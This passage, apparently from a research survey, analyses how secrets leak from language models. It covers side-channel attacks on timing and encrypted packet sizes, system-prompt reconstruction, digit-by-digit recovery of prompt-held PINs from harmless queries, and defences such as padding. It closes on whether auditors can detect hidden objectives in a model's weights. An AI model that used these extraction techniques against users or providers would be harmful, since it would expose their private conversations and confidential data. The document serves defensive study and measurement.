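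Most of these hidden prompts were ordinary instructions, but on two collections of system prompts, the decoder's overlap score fell from 89% to 38% on one and 34% on the other. Nazir and colleagues suggest that training discourages chat models from revealing system prompts. The decoder's unfamiliarity with such prompts probably explains part of the drop too, since further training on just 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51% and 44%.

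A provider can stop returning probabilities, but attackers may still be able to work them out. Some services let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and the size of the adjustment needed to change a reply reveals the original probability. Nazir and colleagues say that removing this option would block their attack but would also take a useful feature away from developers.

Returning only text, generated at temperature zero, prevents an observer from working out the token probabilities by repeated sampling. Morris and colleagues considered this the only foolproof protection for a prompt, but the text itself still depends on the prompt. In the comparison by Nazir and colleagues, a newer method that uses only text recovered 21% of prompts exactly, almost as many as Morris and colleagues had recovered from probabilities.

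### Response time

Response time depends on content because providers use shortcuts for predictable text. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Text arrives quickly when the draft is right and more slowly when the large model has to correct it.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found that the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones, while the June 2023 release of GPT-4 had shown no difference. They also tested what an eavesdropper could learn from the timing and size of encrypted packets sent by the ChatGPT website. A classifier could tell medical questions from programming questions 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. About half the time, it identified which of ten languages the model was writing in.

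Such classifiers can stop working without warning. The accuracy of one that Carlini and Nasr trained on GPT-3.5 fell to chance after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. Two Claude models remained as vulnerable as before over the same period.

In one laboratory test, Carlini and Nasr put a number from 1 to 1,000 in the prompt and told the model not to reveal it. This instruction affected what the model wrote but not how long the computation took. The observer could add a question to the prompt but could see only the response time. Carlini and Nasr looked for yes/no questions about the first digit that the large model answered correctly but the small one always answered "no". When the true answer was "yes", the large model had to correct the small model's draft, which caused a delay. Their first question revealed the answer 56% of the time, and the best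 rewording did so 97% of the time.

They also tried to find such questions automatically using the models' weights. The search failed when there were many possible numbers, even though they already knew of a question that worked.

Speculative decoding also affects how many tokens arrive at once, which the size of encrypted packets can reveal. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* to infer which drafted tokens were correct. When the drafts came from a confidential datastore, the researchers could extract its contents at more than 25 tokens per second.

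On shared servers, the timing of a reply can depend on other people's requests. A server may save its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes attacks that use this difference to reconstruct other users' prompts. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) describes earlier work that recovered system prompts in a similar way.

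Providers can turn off these shortcuts or stop sharing saved work between customers, but either change makes the service slower or more expensive. Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate instead, with empty messages when no token is ready. Sending a message every 80 milliseconds would increase traffic by less than 10% and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. Sending one every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50% to 300%.

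A reply sent at a constant rate still reveals its length. *Time Will Tell* uses the total time to estimate the number of tokens, which can reveal the language of a translation or the category a model assigned to a document. Turning off the shortcuts doesn't prevent this, because a model that writes one token at a time takes longer to write a longer reply.

### The size of encrypted packets

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. Many chatbots used to send each token as soon as the model produced it, so the packet sizes revealed the length of each token. For "I have an itchy rash", an eavesdropper would see lengths of 1, 4, 2, 5 and 4, ignoring spaces.

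Many sentences fit the same token lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to find the most likely one, using example replies from the chatbot and the sentences they had already reconstructed. They report success on 38% of complete GPT-4 replies, but they counted a reconstruction as successful if its similarity in meaning to the original exceeded 0.5, where 1 is identical. One such success turned a sentence about alcohol harming the liver into one about alcohol harming sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned the general topic but been misled about the medical condition.

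In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on a sensitive topic. They sent 28 commercial models questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted replies. They scored each classifier on how well it found the money laundering conversations without raising false alarms. The score was above 98% for 12 models and 71% for the least vulnerable one, while guessing would score about 50%.

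McDonald and Bar Or also project that for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. The experiment is too small to establish this. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.026% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, there would be about 13 false alarms for each target conversation found, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic.

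The best-known countermeasures are padding, which adds meaningless data to each packet, and batching, which sends several tokens together. Cloudflare added random padding after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. After McDonald and Bar Or reported theirs, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or had not responded by November 2025. All the scores above predate these fixes.

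In tests on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect, random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping tokens worked much better in simulations on most other models. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 99% on them.

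### A user's conversation and a model's secret

Most of these experiments measure what an eavesdropper learns about a user's conversation. The table converts some of the results into lower bounds on min-entropy leakage, assuming all candidates were equally likely.

| What the observer inferred | Study | Accuracy | Guessing | Leakage | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or programming question, GPT-4 | Carlini and Nasr | 79% | 50% | 0.66 bits | 1 bit |
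| Which of ten languages, GPT-4 | Carlini and Nasr | 49% | 10% | 2.29 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Which of 50 prompts, hardest case at temperature 1 | Wei and colleagues | 24% | 2% | 3.58 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Which of six kinds of request | Pouryousef and colleagues | 67.4% | 16.7% | 2.02 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Which of ten models was replying | Pouryousef and colleagues | 95.7% | 10% | 3.26 bits | 3.32 bits |

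We can infer little from the first four rows about how much a withheld secret would leak, because the topic or language of a conversation affects almost every word of the reply, while a PIN in the system prompt may only slightly change the probabilities of a few words.

Unlike an eavesdropper, a user or auditor can also read the text. If every token travels in its own packet, the text determines the packet sizes, so the sizes add nothing for someone who has read it, and I(S;T|O) in the formula at the start of this section is zero. Response time can add something, because the same text may arrive faster or slower depending on how well the small model predicted it. Token probabilities can add much more, because they also show how likely the model was to write other tokens.

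The secret-number experiment shows that timing can reveal information a model has been told to withhold. But Carlini and Nasr note that an observer who could read the replies would probably just persuade the model to state the number. Timing would matter more for a secret that the model reliably refused to disclose.

The model's identity, in the last row of the table, is closer to a secret in the weights, because a provider may not want to say which model it uses. Two of the ten models shared a base, Qwen3-14B, but one had extra training in scientific reasoning. The classifier identified 100% of the replies from one and 96.7% from the other, so the extra training had changed the traffic, probably by changing what the model wrote. But Pouryousef and colleagues had labelled examples from both models and ran all the models on their own server. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has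 no labelled examples of it, and telling two models apart doesn't show what information is concealed in either.

### Why hiding one signal doesn't bound the rest

*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) defines size padding as a defence that changes the sizes of packets but not their timing or direction. Even perfect padding, which makes every packet the same size, therefore removes only part of the leak. If Z is the size of the packets and T their timing, then

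I(S;Z,T) = I(S;T) + I(S;Z|T).

Perfect padding reduces the second term to zero and leaves the first unchanged. The first term can be large. In a test of AI agents working in teams, Pouryousef and colleagues used all features of the traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, with about 85% accuracy. Without features based on size, they were still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

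Random padding doesn't even remove the second term. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each one-token packet, and one topic's tokens average half a byte longer than another's. The padding hides that difference in a single packet, but over 1,000 packets the expected totals differ by 500 bytes, while the padding gives each total a standard deviation of only about 290 bytes.

Sending tokens in batches may not remove a timing leak if an observer can also see packet sizes. Claude 3 Opus sometimes sent several tokens in one packet, which disrupted the timing pattern, and Carlini and Nasr could at first distinguish two requests only 60% of the time. They then used the size of each packet to work out how many tokens it contained, which raised their accuracy to 100%.

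A defence can also create a new signal. *Mirage* (2026) describes a server that delays the first token to hide whether it has reused saved work. If the model keeps generating tokens during the delay, they arrive in a burst afterwards, which reveals the delay.

To bound what an eavesdropper learns, a provider has to control everything the eavesdropper can see. For example, it could start every reply after the same delay, send packets of equal size at a constant rate, and extend each reply to one of eight lengths. The eavesdropper could then distinguish only eight outcomes, so each reply would leak at most 3 bits. This limit would hold for any secret, but only against an eavesdropper who can't read the text. It also wouldn't cover the traffic from the user's requests, and Pouryousef and colleagues identified the kind of request 52% of the time from that traffic alone.

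## Secrets placed in a model's prompt

Anyone using a chatbot can read its replies, even without access to timing, packet sizes or token probabilities, and text in the prompt affects those replies even when it is irrelevant to the request. In an example from *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025), a model completed "He likes red. He works as a" with "firefighter". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) named this effect semantic leakage and measured it in 13 models. *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that the effect persists when the irrelevant detail describes a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". In 2026, several research groups tested whether information still leaks when the prompt tells the model to keep it secret.

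### A secret word in a story

Holtzman and West gave seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a secret word such as "violin", "patience" or "copper". In the system prompt, they instructed the model not to mention the word or hint at it. They then asked for a short story. The stories were about 450 words long, and none contained its secret word. A second copy of the same model read two stories with different secrets and picked the one written with a given word as the secret. Random guessing would be right half the time.

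There were 15 words and one story per word. Each pair of stories gave four trials, because either word could be the target and either story could come first. This made 420 trials per model. Using both orders cancels the guessers' position bias. With only one order, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time.

The table gives the results for this instruction and for a stricter one to avoid every theme, image or word choice associated with the secret. Where accuracy is below 50%, the min-entropy leakage figure is for an observer who reverses every guess.

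| Model | Accuracy, told not to reveal | Leakage | Accuracy, told to avoid all associations | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 0.67 bits | 26.7% | 0.55 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 0.64 bits | 25.0% | 0.58 bits |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 0.63 bits | 47.5% | 0.07 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 0.50 bits | 26.0% | 0.57 bits |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 0.35 bits | 30.3% | 0.48 bits |
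| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 0.15 bits | 21.0% | 0.66 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 0.22 bits | 8.8% | 0.87 bits |

Under the first instruction, accuracy was between 64% and 79% for five models. Some stories disclosed the secret quite openly. When the secret was "violin", Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument and its bow. When it was "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

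In a harder test, the guesser saw one story and no candidate words, and had up to 20 guesses to name the secret. It succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts for Opus 4.6 and 13 of 30 for DeepSeek, but in at most one for each of GPT-5.4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 420 trials are weaker evidence than they seem, because they reuse the same 15 stories. Even if nothing leaked, the guesser would find some stories more suggestive of copper than others, so its accuracy for "copper" could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on where the copper story happened to rank. Averaged over 15 words, this luck has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Holtzman and West's significance tests treat the trials as independent, which implies a standard deviation of only 2.4 points. Luck can't plausibly explain the results near 78%, but it could explain Grok 4's 63.9% or either of the results just below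 50%. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% on two other sets of 15 words (41.0% and 32.6%), so its reversal may well be real.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of words. With randomly chosen common nouns, such as "judge" and "ice", it fell to between 60% and 70% for the four most readable models. The choice of guesser can matter as much. Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, while DeepSeek itself did so 78% of the time. All these accuracies are therefore lower bounds on what a better guesser could learn.

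### Writing away from the secret

Under the stricter instruction, accuracy fell far below 50% for every model except DeepSeek. For example, when the secret was "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and speeds off in a car, so a guesser looking for whichever of two stories shows more patience will choose the wrong one.

Guesses for GPT-5.4 had the lowest accuracy in the table, but an observer who reversed them all would be right 91.2% of the time. The min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂(0.912 / 0.5), or 0.87 bits out of a possible 1, the highest in the table. Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also leaked more by this measure under the stricter instruction than under the milder one.

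These bits measure only how much an observer who already knows the word learns about which of two stories goes with it. An observer with one story and no candidate words learned much less. Across all seven models, the stricter instruction cut the number of times the guesser named the secret from 45 in 210 attempts to 2. The instruction therefore makes a secret harder to guess, but it can help someone check a suspicion about it.

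The observer also has to know when to reverse the guesses. Holtzman and West told the guesser to look for topics a story seemed to avoid. This raised accuracy above 50% for Opus 4.6 (59.5%) and Grok 4 (69.8%), but not for the other four models they report. An observer who can query the same model with known secrets could find out whether its stories tend toward the secret or away from it.

A model can leak information about a secret word by avoiding it, as Sonnet 4.6 did. Under the stricter instruction, it wrote 15 stories, one for each secret word, and set 10 or 11 of them in a lighthouse. When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room instead. If all 15 words are equally likely, a story set outside a lighthouse raises the probability that the secret is "lighthouse" from 1 in 15 to 1 in 4 or 5.

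### Decoys

Holtzman and West also gave the model a second word to focus on as a decoy and told it to mention neither word. For Llama 4, the guesser's accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while it identified the decoy 71% of the time. Decoys lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 but did not protect Sonnet 4.6's secret.

The experiment paired each secret with a fixed decoy. A real service would have to choose decoys at random, because anyone who knew a fixed pairing could infer the secret from the decoy.

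The guesser named the secret in 12 of 75 attempts and the decoy in 9, but never both from the same story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards only one concept at a time. With numbers this small, though, there would be no overlap about one time in five by chance.

### Recovering numbers from harmless replies

Fairoze and colleagues define leakage through an inference game between a challenger and an adversary. Before the game, the adversary writes system prompts containing secrets they chose, sends harmless requests to the public model, and trains a decoder on the replies. The challenger then draws a new secret and puts it in a prompt the adversary can't see. The adversary sends a limited number of harmless requests, reads the replies, and guesses some property of the secret. In the main experiment, the secret is a random number and the adversary guesses each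 digit.

The adversary must know which model is running and how many digits the secret has. The system prompt must also single out the number as confidential. The adversary sees only sampled text and doesn't need to know the exact wording of the system prompt.

The harmless requests included lists of random numbers, recipes and quizzes. For each model, the table reports the best result from any combination of request, decoder and number of replies that Fairoze and colleagues tried.

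| Digits in the secret | Strongest results | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of secrets recovered, for six of eight models | 10% |
| 2 | 100% of secrets recovered, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 | 82% of secrets recovered for Opus 4.6, 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 | 41% of digits correct, for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

The first digit leaked most. With eight-digit secrets, the decoder always recovered it from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

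For four-digit secrets, the best attack on Opus 4.6 worked one digit at a time. The attacker asked for 100 random four-digit numbers, guessed the first digit of the secret from the reply, then asked for 100 numbers beginning with that digit, and so on. This raised recovery from 44% to 82% on Opus 4.6, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro it recovered only 23% of secrets, compared with 44% for fixed requests. Preparing the attack on Opus 4.6 took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000, but the resulting decoder could be used against anyone whose data the model holds.

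The perfect score on two-digit secrets came from a test in which every number had also appeared in training. A real attacker could also train on every number, since there are only 100. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues kept ten two-digit numbers out of the training data. The decoder then got 70% of digits right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43% for Opus 4.6 and 11% for Sonnet 4.6, which had scored 98.5% in the main test. Part of the gap may arise because the main test reports only the best combination for each model. Overlap between training and test secrets doesn't affect the 82% result for four-digit secrets, because that attack used different secrets for each.

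Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano resisted the attack. The decoder recovered a single digit 99% of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time from GPT-5.4 nano, but Fairoze and colleagues state that it never beat chance on secrets of four or more digits. However, they also report that accuracy on the first digit of eight-digit secrets exceeded 30% for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast seems to have leaked something even with secrets of that length.

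Secrets also leak through parts of a reply other than its numbers. In a further test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 requests that real people had sent to chatbots and deleted every digit from the models' replies. A decoder that used numerical summaries of the text's meaning still recovered a one-digit secret 61% of the time from Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.4, a decoder based on the length of the reply was right 41% of the time.

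They also extracted nine-digit US social security numbers from AI assistants by inserting instructions into the prompt. Those instructions made the model encode the secret, so the attack provides little evidence about ordinary leakage.

### Perfect accuracy with 2.06 bits remaining

The decoder recovered every two-digit test secret from Opus 4.6, yet Fairoze and colleagues report a "channel entropy" of 2.06 bits, which they describe as the adversary's remaining uncertainty. A two-digit number contains 6.64 bits, so this figure seems to imply that nearly a third of the secret was not recovered.

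The measure is the decoder's cross-entropy, summed over the digits, so it penalises a decoder for being unsure even when its best guess is right. A total of 2.06 bits is 1.03 bits per digit. A decoder would get this score if it always gave the correct digit a probability of 49% and split the rest evenly among the other nine, in which case its best guess would always be right.

The decoder's cross-entropy therefore implies a leakage of at least 6.64 − 2.06 = 4.58 bits. The accuracy gives a better bound. With about 100 test secrets and no errors, the true accuracy is at least 97% with 95% confidence, so the leakage is at least 6.25 bits by Fano's inequality. Both bounds are slightly optimistic because they come from the best of many combinations, and the two results may come from different decoders.

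A cross-entropy can also exceed the 6.64 bits that the observer started with. For GPT-5.4 nano it was about 11 bits in the test with ten unfamiliar numbers, and the decoder got only 4% to 6% of digits right. Accuracy below chance was a sign of leakage in the story experiment, but here it probably has a simpler cause. Leaving ten numbers out of the training data makes their digits rarer there, so a decoder that learns only which digits are common will tend to guess the wrong ones.

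### Memories of a user

Some chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. Fairoze and colleagues took 15 such facts about one fictional user, put a random selection of them in the prompt of Opus 4.6, and asked it to do tasks such as writing an email to a performance review committee. The adversary read the output and guessed whether a particular fact had been in the prompt.

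Each adversary's score is its advantage, the share of present facts it correctly reports as present minus the share of absent facts it wrongly reports as present. A trained decoder had an advantage of 0.319, while a language model that read the email for signs of the fact had an advantage of 0.058. If each fact is in the prompt half the time, min-entropy leakage is log₂(1 + advantage), or 0.40 bits for the decoder and 0.08 bits for the language model. In one case, the decoder detected that the prompt mentioned two books on adoption, although the email discussed neither the books nor adoption.

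Much of the difference comes from the two adversaries' different false alarm rates. The language model raised a false alarm for only 2.4% of absent facts and found 8.2% of those present. At the same false alarm rate, the trained decoder found 14.0%, which is 1.7 times as many. The decoder was also trained on data from the same user, so the experiment doesn't show that a decoder could detect facts about a user it wasn't trained on.

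### Does avoiding a number give it away?

Fairoze and colleagues propose that models leak a number because they avoid it. Suppose a model asked for random two-digit numbers never writes the secret one and picks the other 99 equally often. Each number it writes then leaks log₂(100/99), or about 0.015 bits. After about 510 numbers on average, an observer has seen all the others and can identify the secret as the missing one.

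They define suppression as 1 minus the ratio of the secret's actual frequency to its frequency under random choice. It is 1 if the model never writes the secret and 0 if it writes it as often as random choice would. Across the eight models, the rankings by suppression and leakage closely matched, with a correlation of 0.95. But this mostly reflects the gap between models that leaked heavily and models that hardly leaked. Among the three leakiest models the correlation was 0.50, which is no evidence of a relationship with only three points. Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

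In a more direct test, the prompt contained several numbers, only one of which was marked confidential. In the models that leaked, the decoder recovered the confidential number far more often than chance and the others at about the chance rate. Being in the prompt was therefore not enough to make a number recoverable.

The decoder's accuracy on Opus 4.6 also depended on the wording of the instruction. It got 64% of digits right under a long, formal confidentiality policy but only 5% under a one-line request to keep the secret private. The decoder had seen neither wording in training, so its failure on the short request may not mean that nothing leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

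However, avoiding the exact number can't explain the results for longer secrets. If a model wrote every four-digit number except the secret equally often, the share beginning with the secret's first digit would fall from 10% to 9.99%. No decoder could detect that difference in a list of 100 numbers, yet the attack on Opus 4.6 must have found the first digit at least 82% of the time. The model must have changed how often it wrote whole groups of numbers, which this measure of suppression doesn't capture.

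In their PIN experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B leaked the PIN in its prompt and showed no sign of avoiding it. The model included the exact PIN in about 2% of its lists of ten even numbers, which is more often than chance, since random lists would include an even PIN 0.2% of the time and an odd one never. After discarding exact and close matches, they tried to identify the PIN among all 10,000 possibilities using about 20 lists. They recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and 36 of the 50 were among their top five guesses.

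Stricter instructions reduced the leak in this experiment. With the basic instruction, accuracy in choosing among five conditions was 79% on this run. It fell to 60% when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect its numbers, 50% when it said to act as if there were no password, and 44% when it warned of an audit for leaks, which is still more than double the rate expected from guessing.

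Secrecy instructions also reduced leakage in most of the stories. When Holtzman and West gave the models a word without asking them to hide it, accuracy was 97% to 100% for four of the five models they tested this way. For the fifth, Opus 4.6, it was 78% with or without the secrecy instruction.

Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) report in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so, especially after a long distracting text. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked inside a small Llama model for traces of forbidden concepts in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. The traces were strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when the prompt forbade it, and weakest when the prompt didn't mention it. The model never named a forbidden concept, but its text was slightly closer in meaning to that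 concept than text it wrote when the prompt left the concept out.

Mentioning a secret in the prompt can pull a model's writing towards it, while forbidding the model to mention the secret pushes the writing away. Either effect leaks information, and the leak disappears only if the two cancel out for every possible secret. Avoidance of the secret probably explains some of the leakage from the models that Fairoze and colleagues tested, but it isn't a general cause of leakage.

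### Where the tests found no leak

Holtzman and West conclude that models cannot prevent this leakage, even when told to, but they found no leak in some of their tests. When they asked for short jokes, accuracy was between 46% and 55% for every model. Five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only for Llama 4. Jokes with a long, elaborate setup leaked for some models, with accuracy of 72% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70% for DeepSeek.

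Their explanation is that a secret can leak only when the model has some choice in what it writes, and other experiments support this. Fairoze and colleagues found almost no leakage of two-digit secrets in responses to creative or conversational requests, which gave the decoder few numbers to work with. The explanation also fits the control by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which the lists hardly varied and identification was no better than guessing.

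The short jokes do vary, though, partly with whether the prompt contains a secret. With a secret in the prompt, Opus 4.6 told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words and one about a library for the other four. Without a secret, it told the library joke all 15 times. Anyone who knew this could infer from the atom joke that the prompt contained a secret, or at least differed from the ordinary one. The guesser missed this signal because it was looking for a connection between the joke and the word. Similarly, DeepSeek's 47.5% under the stricter instruction could mean that its jokes leaned towards some secrets and away from others.

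Leakage also seemed to disappear in small models. Holtzman and West found none in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (weights), but accuracy was 84% with 70 billion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, accuracy was 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 or 27 billion. If each model read its own stories, as in the main experiment, the small models may have leaked the secret but failed to detect it. Bhardwaj and colleagues identified PINs from single lists written by similarly small models, including one with 7 billion parameters, by calculating how likely each list was.

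Smilga tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and did not tell them to keep anything secret. The smallest was generally among the least affected by irrelevant details, but the 3-billion-parameter model was usually more affected than the largest. The smaller models often wrote the same continuation whatever colour the prompt mentioned. This suggests that size affects the results partly because larger models respond to more of the prompt.

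Some combinations of model and task leaked nothing that these observers could detect, so the claim that models can't stop the leak is too strong. But most of these results come from a decoder or guesser that failed, and a failure like that can't establish an upper bound on the leak.

### Defences

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) proposes checking each reply before the user sees it. The method compares the average probability of the reply's tokens with typical values for replies written with and without the system prompt. If the reply seems to depend on the system prompt, the model writes a new reply using a harmless substitute prompt.

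Simply blocking suspicious replies would create another leak. In one example, the system prompt limits emails to 100 words, and the attacker asks the model to repeat "I draft at most" followed by a guess. The filter blocks guesses close to 100 and lets the others through, so the blocked replies reveal the limit.

Jiang and colleagues' defence against attacks that asked a Llama model to repeat its instructions reduced the similarity between the replies and the hidden prompt from 91.0 to 73.1, on a scale with a maximum of 100. Replies written without the prompt scored 73.2. The defence was slightly weaker against reconstruction from ordinary questions, with a score of 85.0 compared with 83.0 without the prompt. These tests measure how much of the prompt's text an attacker can recover. They don't show whether the method would stop a decoder trained to detect a PIN in lists of numbers, where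 each reply may look normal.

Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the model's scores for number tokens. The number of PINs they recovered fell from four out of six to one, and to none with more noise. They caution that this doesn't establish that the defence works, because they also stored the model's weights at different precisions in the tests with and without noise.

A change of style can defeat a particular detector. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) describes a way to detect copied system prompts from a model's outputs. On one set of short tasks, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the detector's score from 0.978 to 0.547, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The copied prompt still affected the replies, so another detector might have found it.

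Only a limit built into how the model generates text can provide a guarantee against every observer. *InvisibleInk* (2025) provides such a guarantee for confidential reference texts by using differential privacy and limiting how far each text can shift the model's token scores. But *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that someone has to decide which prompts the guarantee should make hard to tell apart. Anything those prompts all share remains unprotected.

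Jiang and colleagues note that perfect privacy requires withholding the prompt from the model. This is practical for a password, which ordinary software can check without the model seeing it, but not for confidential instructions, which are useful only if they affect the replies.

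## What it means for a hidden objective to leak

An objective in a model's weights, like a confidential instruction in its prompt, matters only because it changes what the model does, so it may seem bound to show in the outputs eventually. The definitions of leakage still apply, with the objective as the secret and the replies to a set of test prompts as the observable, but the channel is harder to define than it was for a PIN.

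Testing a different objective requires training another model. Two models with the same objective but different training examples will write differently, so the channel's row for an objective is an average over all the models that might have it.

Several replies from one model can together leak more than the sum of what each leaks alone, even when they come from separate conversations. Suppose half of the models with objective A always open with "Sure" and the other half always open with "Of course", while every model with objective B picks between the two at random each time. A single reply leaks nothing, because both openings are equally likely under either objective. But ten replies from one model that all open the same way are strong evidence for A, since under B that happens only once in 512 times.

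### Four things an output might reveal

An output might reveal that a model has a hidden objective, which objective it is, when it activates, or what the model will do next. As a toy example, suppose half of all models have no hidden objective. The rest have one of four objectives and one of eight activation conditions, all equally likely, and every prompt meets exactly one condition.

| What the auditor wants to know | Uncertainty before any test |
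|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hidden objective | 1 bit |
| Which objective it has, if any | 2 bits for a model that has one |
| Which condition activates it | 3 bits for a model that has one |
| Whether the model will act on it when given a particular prompt | 0.34 bits |

An auditor can learn one of these without the others. If a model becomes oddly evasive when asked about its goals, that may show that it has a hidden objective without narrowing down which one. An auditor who knows that a particular prompt doesn't meet the activation condition can predict the reply without knowing what the objective is.

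Experiments differ in what they ask auditors to find. Sheshadri and colleagues ask auditors to name the hidden behaviour and count the attempt as a success if any of ten guesses is correct. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tell some auditors whom the model favours and others when it does so. A claim that an objective "leaks" should therefore specify which of the four things the outputs reveal.

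### Can anyone list the possible objectives?

The argument that outputs alone can bound this leakage has four premises: the possible objectives can be listed, each has a prior probability, each determines the probability of every reply, and the tested prompts represent the prompts that matter. If all four are true, an auditor can fill in the channel's table, which gives the probability of each reply under each objective, and calculate how often an audit would catch each objective.

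One objection to the list is that it has no natural end. If an objective can favour any of 1,000 beneficiaries in any of 100 ways under any of 10,000 conditions, there are already a billion possible objectives.

One reply is that auditors rarely need the exact objective. They can sort objectives into "harmful" and "harmless" and choose a gain function that rewards only that distinction. But the row for "harmful" is then an average over many objectives, and its entries depend on how likely each one is, so the difficulty is now in choosing the prior rather than the list.

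An overlong list of objectives does little harm to an upper bound. Expanding the list from a thousand equally likely objectives to a billion raises their entropy only from about 10 bits to 30. Mistakes in the list matter more for a lower bound, because it covers only the objectives listed.

### Where would the prior come from?

Nobody has statistics on how often ordinary training produces each kind of hidden objective. In experiments with planted objectives, the researchers choose how often each kind appears.

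In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write less toxic text, then tried to infer its objective by comparing its completions with those of the original model. To do this, they assumed that the objective is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text, and that each weight initially follows a bell curve centred on zero. A standard formula gave the probability that the trained model would prefer one completion over another. As they compared more pairs of completions, the range of plausible weights narrowed.

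That narrowing covers only objectives of the assumed form, in which the reward depends only on the completion and not on the prompt. Such a reward can't represent an objective like "favour this politician, but only when the user holds extreme views". The auditor also needs a copy of the model from before it acquired the objective.

An auditor can calculate an upper bound on leakage without choosing a prior by using capacity, the largest leakage under any prior. The smallest leakage under any prior is no use as a lower bound because it is always zero: an observer who is already certain of the objective has nothing to learn. A useful lower bound has to take another form, such as a minimum chance of detecting each objective together with a maximum false alarm rate.

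These rates don't depend on the prior. If an audit catches 90% of hidden objectives and never raises a false alarm, a clean result divides the odds of a hidden objective by ten, whatever they were before. People with different priors may still disagree about whether the model is safe, but they agree on how much the audit changes the odds.

### Objectives that produce the same replies

If every reply has the same probability under one objective as under another, the two objectives have identical rows in the channel and no observer can tell them apart from the outputs. Objectives with the same row form a group, and an observer can learn at most which group the model's objective belongs to. Eight equally likely objectives have 3 bits of entropy, but if they fall into groups of four, two, one and one, the outputs can leak at most 1.75 bits, however many replies the auditor collects.

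Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, has worked out some of these groups. It represents a goal as a reward function, R(s, a, s′), which gives the reward for taking action a in situation s when situation s′ follows. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best course of action stays the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the reward changes to

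R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Any other change can alter the best course of action in some environment.

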